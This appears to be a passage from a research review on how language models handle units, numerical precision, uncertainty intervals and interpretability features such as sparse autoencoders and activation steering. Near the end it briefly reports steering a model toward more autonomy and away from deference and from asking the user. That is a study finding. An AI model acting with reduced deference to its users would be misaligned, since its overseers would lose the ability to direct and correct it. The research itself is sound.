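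The low figure of 0.022 is weaker evidence than its contrast with 0.763 suggests. Suppose a model always prefers the right answer by the same amount, so that its preference is +1 or −1. If the margins are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the best straight line has a slope of 0.15. It explains 75% of the variation overall but only 3% for margins within 0.2 of zero, because the line barely rises over that range while the preference jumps from −1 to +1. So a formula based on the margin would do badly near equality even for a model that made no mistakes. The sign of the margin would have been a fairer comparison, but it isn't among the features that Sasaki and colleagues list.

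The 0.763 is better evidence. When two nearly equal lengths have different units, the one with the larger number has the smaller unit, so the two signs give no hint of the right answer. They would explain almost none of a perfect model's preferences in such cases. If the test included pairs in the same unit, some of the 0.763 may come from those pairs, because the larger number is always right there. But together with the many errors near equality, the result suggests that the model relies heavily on rough cues. Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic, where they found many small rules instead of one general method.

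### Swapping part of one comparison into another

A formula can predict a model's preferences without describing anything that the model computes. Sasaki and colleagues therefore changed the activations too, using interchange interventions. In this method, researchers run the model on a base question and a source question. They take the part of the source run's activations that is supposed to hold some variable, copy it into the base run, and check whether the answer changes as it would if only that variable had changed.

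It is hard to find the right part to copy, because a variable may be spread over many coordinates. Suppose a model stores a variable as the sum of two activations, which are (3, 1) in the base run and (5, 5) in the source run. Copying the variable from the source run into the base run should change the sum from 4 to 10. Copying only the first coordinate gives (5, 1), whose sum is 6. But if we rotate the axes by 45°, the sum lies along one axis and the difference along the other. We can then replace the sum and keep the base run's difference of 2, which gives (6, 4), with the intended sum of 10.

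Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by training. If **h** is a vector of activations, R is the rotation and P₀, P₁ and P₂ each select one group of rotated coordinates, the new activations are

$$\mathbf h^*=R^{-1}\big(P_0R\,\mathbf h_{\text{base}}+P_1R\,\mathbf h_{\text{source 1}}+P_2R\,\mathbf h_{\text{source 2}}\big)$$

Training adjusts R to make the answers after the swap match the predicted ones as often as possible. Researchers then test whether the answers also match on new examples.

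In this study, P₁ was meant to select the number difference and P₂ the unit difference. Suppose the base question compares 2 m with 5 m, so the right answer is 5 m. One source question compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, giving a number difference of 1.96. The other compares 5 cm with 7 mm, giving a unit difference of 1. The sum, 2.96, is positive, so the model should switch to the first length in the base question and answer "2 m".

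The swaps had the strongest effect at the last token of the second unit. There, Qwen3-4B-Base's answers matched the prediction 88% to 94% of the time across four of its layers, compared with 50% by chance. Sasaki and colleagues also ran the search for other sets of variables, including the two lengths in a common unit, using the same total number of coordinates. These also did better than chance, but never as well as the two differences. The ranking was the same for other models and sets of units.

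This is good evidence that the models compare number with number and unit with unit, but it doesn't show that the comparison is rough, because the two differences add up to exactly the margin. A person could use the same method without error to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m. The number 110 is about 92 times 1.2, and a metre is 100 times a centimetre. Since 100 is more than 92, 1.2 m is longer. This method compares two dimensionless ratios and never expresses either length in the other's unit. The evidence for rough cues is the models' mistakes and the formula with the signs.

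In a preliminary test, Sasaki and colleagues could also decode the margin itself from a middle layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than as a difference in metres. They don't claim to have identified the mechanism, and their linear formulas may miss cues that interact. Their main experiments cover only short answers to single comparisons. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread the comparison over many tokens, so it is less clear where to intervene.

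### The same problem in different forms

Comparing two lengths requires only a choice between two answers, but most calculations require the model to produce a number in the right unit. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this with 3,600 short word problems, each with an exact answer. A program rewrote the problems by replacing decimals with fractions or percentages, whole numbers with scientific notation, digits with words, or larger units with smaller ones (2 m became 200 cm). The requested unit stayed the same, so the right answer did too. This is much like the test for units equivariance, applied to text.

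Each problem had between one and three of these alternative forms. The percentages of correct answers were:

| System | Standard form | Every form of a problem | After a change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit weights | 99.5 | 94.2 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit weights | 99.5 | 93.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 69.9 |

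The three Qwen systems had no trouble with units, and lost more accuracy with fractions. But on the 1,000 problems that had a version in other units, Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, despite its having far more weights than the others (119 billion, of which it uses 6.5 billion for any one token).

Of the model's 301 wrong answers after a change of unit, 265 were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each and the question asks for the total length in metres. The model correctly calculated 3630 centimetres, but then changed the unit without converting the number and gave 3630 metres as its final answer instead of 36.3.

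Mistral Small 4's accuracy depended on the type of problem. It answered 98.0% of problems correctly when adding two volumes and 93.5% when subtracting distances, but only 44.3% when multiplying a length by a count and 61.0% when taking a fraction of a capacity. So the model can convert units, but doesn't do so reliably. Atta-Duncan notes that the cause of the errors can't be identified from the outputs alone.

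The original scoring program greatly understated the models' accuracy. It accepted 14940 and 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, a standard way to write the same number, and the instructions hadn't mentioned this restriction. GPT-OSS-20B therefore scored 1.7% on problems in scientific notation. When Atta-Duncan converted such answers to the accepted notation and scored them again, its score rose to 98.8%, and Mistral Small 4's rose from 0.5% to 99.6%. Under the original scoring, the systems each answered only 57% to 79% of problems correctly in every form.

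Changing the accepted notation had no effect on the carpenter's boards. A program that checks only the format of an answer would accept "3630 meters", which is well formed but wrong. It can also reject a right answer written in a format it doesn't accept. Only comparing an answer with the correct quantity shows whether it is right.

All of these problems come from six templates, and the tests used compressed versions of the models. The results don't show how often the same mistakes would occur in ordinary technical writing.

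### Harder physics and stronger models

Graduate-level physics might produce more unit errors, because it involves more quantities and less familiar units. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 520 calculation problems, mostly about the physics of solids. The best model, Grok 4, solved fewer than 30% of them.

GPT-4o then sorted the mistakes of the other 17 models into eight categories. For each model, it attributed 0 to 6 mistakes to units or dimensions and 123 to 325 to misused concepts or physical models. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 17, had 4 unit or dimension errors, 147 conceptual errors and 116 errors in mathematics or logic.

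These counts probably understate the problem, because GPT-4o could overlook a unit error or classify it as a mathematical one. A model that starts from the wrong formula may get the wrong dimension as a result, and "conceptual error" would then be a reasonable label. Still, correcting every unit error that GPT-4o found would have changed the scores very little.

One problem shows why. It asks for the lifetime of a particle of mass M that decays into two particles of mass m, where μ is the strength of the interaction. The correct answer is

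$$\tau=\frac{8\pi M}{\mu^2}\left(1-\frac{4m^2}{M^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal 1. M, m and μ are then all energies and a time is an inverse energy, so the dimensions match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this answer and ended its solution with a correct check of the dimensions. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote 32π instead of 8π. A check of the dimensions can't detect that mistake, because a factor of 4 has no dimension.

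A different kind of test starts the solution for the model. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In some cases they changed a unit along the way while keeping the value correct. For example, a question asks how many hours Larry jogs in two weeks, and the partial solution states that 8 × 30 minutes = 14,400 seconds. In other cases they inserted a false equation instead. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, compared with the unaltered partial solutions:

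| Model | Loss from a changed unit | Loss from a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 33 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 25 |
| GPT 5.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | none |
| Average of all 13 | 9 | 18 |

False equations reduced small models' performance more than true statements in unexpected units did, but for GPT 5.2 and Qwen3 235B, the true statements were at least as harmful. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that models often check their work when they encounter an arithmetic error, but can continue without mentioning a changed unit.

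The losses for the larger models are uncertain. Each test used only 100 problems, so a loss of 8 points is eight problems, and only the unit losses of Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant. Many of the questions also don't specify a unit. If a question asks only how long something takes, "9,600 seconds" may be a correct answer that the scoring counts as wrong, as Aravindan and Kejriwal warn. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in this test, and these results don't establish whether the newer ones still make such mistakes.

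A model's familiarity with a measurement system may also matter. Atta-Duncan reports that Bui and colleagues (2025) tested models on real-world facts in different measurement systems and found that the models needed more computation at answer time for underrepresented systems. If so, people who use those systems pay more for the same answer, even when it is correct.

### Written conversions, unit-tracking code and structured inputs

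The simplest remedy is to have the model write out the conversion. Sasaki and colleagues examined some outputs from a Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm and correctly chose 46.431 mm as the longer length. When the lengths were far apart, it sometimes just noted that one was much larger, a sensible shortcut. Sasaki and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often the model was right.

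In Atta-Duncan's experiment, the models that wrote longer answers after a change of unit were also more accurate. The Qwen systems typically used 168 to 205 tokens, while Mistral Small 4 typically used 11, which leaves little room to write out a conversion. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer answers caused the higher accuracy. With fractions, Mistral Small 4 typically wrote 109 tokens and still got only 87.4% right. Written steps can also introduce errors, as the partial solutions with changed units show.

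One could also ask the same question in several forms and distrust the model when its answers disagree. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 problems, with three forms of each. The five systems' answers disagreed 122 times, and only one disagreement pointed to a real error. Ordinary rewordings with the same numbers and units led to 15 disagreements. The systems made almost no errors on these problems, so the method might be more useful on harder ones.

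Code can do the conversion exactly. Pint, a software library for units, stores a number together with its unit and applies the rules of dimensional analysis. It converts 3630 centimetres to 36.3 metres and raises an error if a program adds a length to a time. Wang and colleagues recommend checking units and dimensions as a model generates its answer, and connecting models to tools for symbolic and numerical calculation.

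Such a tool makes later steps reliable, but it can't check whether the model has interpreted the question correctly and passed the right quantities. If the model passes 3630 metres when the boards were measured in centimetres, the library can't detect the error. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem in AI Buckingham, where a model confused two properties that share a symbol and then assigned the correct dimensions to the wrong one.

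The remaining approach is to join the number and unit before the model receives them. *TOTEN* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for technical text in Brazilian Portuguese. The system finds each physical quantity and replaces it with a record of its value, its unit and the exponents of the SI's seven base dimensions, which it computes with Pint.

Finding the quantities is difficult, partly because conventions for writing numbers differ. In Brazil, "1.200 m" normally means 1,200 metres, but an English reader would take it to mean 1.2 metres. On four collections of Portuguese text, TOTEN correctly reconstructed between 77.5% and 90.4% of the numbers, compared with 62.7% to 70.3% for the best competing program. Even in the best case, almost one number in ten was wrong before any language model had used it.

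Leitão Filho and colleagues did not test whether these records improve a language model's answers. They argue that splitting numbers and units into fragments causes later errors, which is plausible because tokenisation affects arithmetic. Sasaki and colleagues' comparisons of lengths give some reason to doubt this. Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly into groups of three, yet both showed the same pattern of errors. Most of the short unit names were also single tokens, so the models made mistakes combining units with numbers even when the units had not been split.

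## How many digits mean anything

An answer can have the right value and the right unit and still contain digits that mean nothing. Suppose a runner covers 100 ± 1 m in 9.8 ± 0.1 s. A calculator gives the average speed as 10.20408 m/s. Both measurements are good to about 1%, and for a ratio of two independent measurements the relative errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

$$\frac{\sigma_v}{v}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.1}{9.8}\right)^2}=0.0143$$

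Multiplying by 10.204 gives an error of 0.15, so the speed is 10.20 ± 0.15 m/s and the last three digits on the calculator are meaningless. The usual rule in student laboratories is to give the uncertainty to one or two digits and end the value at the same decimal place, as in the *Hitchhiker's Guide to First Year Physics Labs at UCD* (2010). The formula assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If the distance were 1 m too short and the time 0.1 s too long, the true speed would be 0.21 m/s higher.

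An ordinary regression network would return 10.20408 with no error attached. Someone could propagate the measurement errors through the network by working out how much its output changes when its inputs change, but this would give only part of the error. As *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) explains, the standard rules for propagating errors assume that the formula connecting inputs to output is known, whereas in machine learning the formula itself is uncertain. For example, given a side of 1.50 ± 0.01 m, the small ReLU network that estimated the area of a square outputs 2.50 m². Its slope there is 3, so the propagated error is 0.03 m², but the correct area is 2.25 m², so the actual error is about eight times larger.

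### Networks with a few bits per number

Researchers can test how many digits a network needs by removing some. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) holds about seven significant decimal digits. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1 in BF16.

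A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so small groups of numbers share a scale. Suppose a computer stores each of the activations (1.4, 0.86, −0.35, 0.12) as a whole number from −7 to 7 times a shared scale. With a scale of 0.2, the whole numbers are 7, 4, −2 and 1, which stand for 1.4, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2, a crude but recognisable copy. If the first activation is 140 instead, the scale has to be 20, and the other three all become zero. Rare, very large activations can therefore spoil low-precision arithmetic. One remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it, which spreads a large coordinate over many others.

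Eight bits are usually enough. Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion weights. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), which summarises their results, 8-bit floating-point weights and activations reduced accuracy by less than the measurement noise, and 8-bit integers reduced it by 1% to 3%. Four-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit ones in many uses, provided that the activations kept 16 bits. (In the word problems with equivalent forms, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3.5-9B also had similar scores.)

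Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lowers scores more clearly. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.64% of its original average score in 8-bit floating point but 94.71% with 4-bit integers, even with a rotation. Every 4-bit format in that comparison lost some of the original score. The loss can also depend on the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of the same model lost 3.8 percentage points on school mathematics but only 1.3 on a test of knowledge, with 200 questions in each.

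*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, attributes a loss of 0.74 points to 4-bit activations, because the loss disappeared when the activations had 8 or 16 bits. But with 16-bit activations and 4-bit weights, the model scored 0.75 points higher than the original. Discarding digits is unlikely to have improved the model, so chance can probably shift these scores by about as much as the loss.

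Training needs more digits than running a finished network, because it adds many small changes to each weight. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so repeatedly adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit training methods on models with 8 and 30 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens. Even the best method had to keep selected layers in higher precision to recover the accuracy of 16-bit training.

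Most digits of a typical 16-bit activation carry little information that the network needs. But a network can represent a quantity precisely with imprecise activations. If 10,000 activations estimate the same quantity, each with an independent error of 10%, their average has an error of only 0.1%. Storing a number digit by digit, as language models seem to do, also protects it from small errors.

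### Identical requests, different answers

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, whereas adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.

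A language model performs many additions to compute the probability of each possible next token. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can reverse their order. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different token can change all the text after it.

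*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured how often this happens. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

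A user's answer can change with the number of other people using the server. The server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software adds the numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. Yuan and colleagues had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a graphics processor finish their work, but Thinking Machines shows that this is not the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time.

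With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 short requests in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another program, which gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials normally and one in a deterministic mode. The problem persists, since *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes requests whose output depends on whether the server handles them alone or in a batch.

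These differences can also change benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or almost three problems, and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.71 points. Even the first digit of a 53.3% score from a single BF16 run of the first model is therefore doubtful.

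Fixing the order of additions makes an answer repeatable but not more accurate, since every repetition can contain the same error. The spread between answers to identical requests therefore does not measure how wrong those answers are.

### Attaching an error to a prediction

A network can have a second output for its expected error σ, alongside its prediction μ. If y is the correct answer, a common loss for training both is

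$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

A small σ increases the penalty for errors, and a large σ increases the second term. If the prediction is always off by 0.15 m/s, the loss is lowest at σ = 0.15 m/s. Changing the unit only adds a constant to the loss, so the best σ is still the same speed. This method suits data in which some cases are noisier than others. But σ isn't guaranteed to be accurate, and for unfamiliar inputs it is as much an extrapolation as μ. AlphaFold 3's confidence score, another learned estimate of error, gave little indication of errors when researchers altered the binding sites.

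An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, and the spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of the error. The networks tend to disagree where the data leave several answers open, which can give a useful warning about unfamiliar inputs. But the spread can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Suppose five networks learn the areas of squares with sides up to 3 m, and beyond 3 m they continue in straight lines with slopes between 4.8 and 5.2 m. For a side of 10 m, their answers range from 42.6 to 45.4 m², while the correct area is 100 m².

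Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee. It takes any model, tests it on cases that it didn't train on and uses the errors to set the width of its intervals. For n such calibration cases and a desired coverage of 1 − α, one sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes number

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and a coverage of 90%, k is 18. If the 18th error is 0.3 m/s, the interval for a new runner is the prediction plus or minus 0.3 m/s. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, use a version that widens intervals the model has already given. In both versions, the interval contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the model is. A bad model just gets wide intervals.

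The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. It is also an average over cases, so intervals with 90% coverage overall might cover every ordinary case and miss most of the rare ones. The guarantee does not apply out of distribution. If the small area network were calibrated on sides of up to 3 m, where its error never exceeds 0.25 m², its interval for a side of 10 m would be no wider than 44 ± 0.25 m², although the true area is 100 m².

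### Intervals from language models

A user can also simply ask a language model for an interval. Epstein and colleagues did so with Fermi problems, which ask for rough orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked for statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked for forecasts of 1,000 quantities in the news, and let the models look up earlier articles. In every test, the correct answer fell inside the intervals much less often than it should have:

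| Test | Models | Requested coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | small, older models | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | eleven models from 2025 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | eleven models, the newest from early 2026 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

The questions differ too much for these rows to show a trend over time. But Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally did better than older ones in the same family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage. Hobor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the answers, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning made the intervals wider on average but did not significantly improve their coverage.

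The requested percentage may have little effect on how often the intervals contain the answer. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for 90% coverage on the Fermi problems, its intervals contained the answer to 63% of them, compared with 59% when they asked for 95% and 64% when they asked for 99%. The intervals still carry some information, because all the models in the forecasting test gave relatively wider ones where their estimates were less accurate.

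Qin and Andriushchenko also report that coverage falls as the numbers grow. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%, but above 100,000 most covered less than 65%. They conclude that the models have trouble with scale, which may be true, but the size of a number depends on its unit. One question asks for the silver deficit in millions of ounces, and the answer is 117.6. In ounces, the answer would be 117,600,000, among the largest in the test. A fairer test would include the same quantities in several units.

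Conformal prediction corrected most of the overconfidence, bringing the intervals of Epstein and colleagues to 99% coverage and most of those of Hobor and colleagues close to 95%. But its guarantee applies when the calibration questions come from the same collection as the test questions, as they did here. Someone who asks a model about a new subject has no matching set of questions to calibrate on.

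Most evidence on the newest models is about other kinds of questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98% for almost all of its answers to general questions, and about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

### Significant figures in language models

Few researchers have tested whether language models give a sensible number of digits. In *Number Cookbook* (2024), Yang, Hu and colleagues asked models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to round long numbers to a set number of significant digits without writing out any steps. They called the results unsatisfactory, but those models are now old. The task is also easier than deciding how many digits the data support, because the question states how many to keep.

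Scientific software can lose significant digits as it runs. For example, 10.20 − 10.19 is 0.01, so two numbers with four significant digits leave a result with one. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026) tested whether language models can rewrite formulas to reduce such errors. On formulas containing constants with many digits, the models improved accuracy by 7.9% to 22%, compared with 88.1% for a conventional tool.

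Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *MaterialFigBENCH*, looked directly at digits in a few of their 137 problems about materials. One asks for the greatest load that a metal rod 12.8 mm thick can carry, given a graph of its strength. GPT-4o multiplied 450 N/mm² by 128.7 mm² and usually answered 57,915 N. OpenAI's later models o1 and GPT-5 gave only two digits, such as 58 kN. Yoshitake and colleagues wanted three, so they marked 58 kN wrong but accepted 57,915 N, which rounds correctly to three digits. They conclude that the stronger models handle significant digits worse.

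Error propagation gives a different result for this problem. If the diameter is accurate to 0.05 mm, that alone makes the load uncertain by about 450 N. The final zero of 450 N/mm² may also be only a placeholder, like the zeros of 1200 m, in which case the total uncertainty is nearly 800 N. An answer of 58 kN is then about as precise as the data allow, and the last two digits of 57,915 N are meaningless.

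## Whether activations can be read as quantities

Anyone can check an answer of 57,915 N, because it is a load, in newtons, calculated from known data. An activation has no such description, but interpretability researchers often treat activations as measurements. They take an activation vector's direction to represent a concept and its length to represent how much of that concept is present. If they are right, networks contain something close to quantities, with a value and a meaning but no stated unit or precision.

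### Activations as variables

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a computer program available only as binary code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory. To understand a line such as y = x + 5, a reader has to know what x and y represent, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Understanding the program therefore requires dividing its memory into variables and working out what each one represents. Olah considers this arguably the central task in understanding networks too.

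Single neurons would be convenient variables, and functions like ReLU encourage networks to use them that way, because they act on each neuron separately. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions that combine many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it, makes two claims about these directions. Concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity. In symbols,

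$$\mathbf x=z_1\mathbf d_1+z_2\mathbf d_2+\dots$$

where **x** is the vector of activations, each **d** is the direction of a concept and each z is its intensity. A weak version of the hypothesis covers some concepts and a strong version covers all of them. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version is false for some models.

### More features than coordinates

Networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show how it works:

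$$\mathbf d_1=(1,\,0)\qquad \mathbf d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)\qquad \mathbf d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If only the first feature is present, with intensity 2, the activations are (2, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct intensities.

If the first two features are both present with intensity 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear half as strong as they are. If all three are equally strong, they cancel and every reading is zero. In superposition, a reading can therefore depend on which other features are present.

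A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature values **f**, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf f+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

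$$\lVert\hat{\mathbf x}-\mathbf x\rVert^2+\lambda\,(f_1+f_2+\dots)$$

where the second term penalises large values and pushes most of them to zero. Nobody specifies which concepts the features should match. Researchers look at the texts that give a feature its highest values and name the feature after what those texts have in common.

Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

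### What a feature value of 8 means

Suppose an autoencoder gives a "legal language" feature a value of 8. Autoencoders can be rescaled in the same way as ReLU networks, so multiplying the feature's encoder weights and constant by 10 and dividing its direction by 10 would change the value to 80 without changing the reconstruction. During training, rescaling could also make the penalty on feature values almost disappear, by making every value tiny and every direction long.

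*Aligned Training* (2026) describes two conventions that prevent this. One fixes the length of every direction at 1. The other multiplies each value in the penalty by the length of its direction, so the penalty depends only on their product.

If directions have length 1, a value of 8 means that the feature adds a vector of length 8 to the activations. That length is still arbitrary. If someone multiplied everything that enters the residual stream by 10, including the embeddings, the feature's contribution would have length 80. Most current language models would still produce the same text, because their normalising steps would cancel the factor.

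The penalty also distorts the values by shrinking them. For a single feature whose true contribution has length c, training minimises (f − c)² + λf, and the best f is c − λ/2. With λ = 1, true values of 8 and 4 become 7.5 and 3.5. Their ratio changes from 2 to 2.14, so even "twice as much legal language" is no longer exact. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this shrinkage as the reconstructed magnitude divided by the original, where 1 means no shrinkage.

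Some autoencoders have no such penalty and simply keep the largest values. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found a different problem with these. The encoder's score for a feature with weights **w** is

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x=\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf x\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between **w** and **x**. The score grows with the length of the whole activation vector. Suppose two tokens have activations that point the same way, but one vector is four times as long. The next layer normalises both and receives almost the same input, while the autoencoder might give the feature a value of 8 for one token and 32 for the other.

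Naihin and Stambler replaced the length in this formula with a power of it, $\lVert\mathbf x\rVert^a$, and learned $a$ during training. An exponent of 1 gives the usual score, and an exponent of 0 ignores length. On the model Qwen3-8B, the learned exponent was 0.26 when all features shared one. When each feature had its own, the exponents averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

A further test measured how well the single best feature could identify a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Accuracy averaged over eight tasks was 81.3% for the new autoencoder, which uses separate exponents, and 66.7% for the standard one, which uses the usual score, although both reconstructed the activations equally well overall. Many of the standard autoencoder's features had no counterpart in the new one. These features responded 22 times more to the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors than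 to the quarter with the shortest, so they mostly detected vector length.

Length is still useful, however. Fixing the exponent at zero made training collapse, because the decoder still has to rebuild vectors of the right length. The usual score was also 3.5 percentage points better at detecting sentiment, possibly because length carries information about sentiment. A language model judged only about a fifth of the features in each design interpretable, so the new score didn't make a typical feature easier to explain.

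### Whether doubling a feature doubles its effect

If the length of a feature's vector represents an amount, doubling the length should have a predictable effect on the output. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple α of some direction to the activations while the model generates text.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded almost linearly to steering towards five moral values, including authority and loyalty. For each value, a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the response, both for general steering directions and for autoencoder features. These results come from each value's best layer, so they don't show how linear the response typically is.

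Other curves level off or reverse. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a trait grew stronger as the coefficient increased, peaked at low to moderate values and then weakened, while the text became steadily less coherent. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that activations shifted as soon as a scaling factor was raised and then hardly changed as it increased further, although this experiment measured only the activations and not the model's behaviour.

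Normalisation could account for much of this. Suppose the activations have length 10 and steering adds a vector of length α at a right angle to them. After division by the total length, the two parts have these sizes:

| α | Steered feature | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Raising the steering strength from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the feature, while raising it from 20 to 40 increases the feature by only 8% and nearly halves everything else, including whatever keeps the text coherent. Under this simple explanation, the response is roughly linear for weak steering and levels off for strong steering. The experiments did not test this explanation, and later layers add further nonlinear steps.

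It can't be the whole explanation, because traits in the same model can respond differently. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three kinds of curve for five traits. Autonomy and deference increased with α until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate values of α, then changed to a new stable behaviour at high values. Steering for persistence or risk calibration only suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, without replacing it.

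The study concludes that coherence depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. One of its examples is weak evidence for this. The autonomy vector worked at α = 3 and the deference vector did not, but the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the same α pushed the activations 2.7 times as far.

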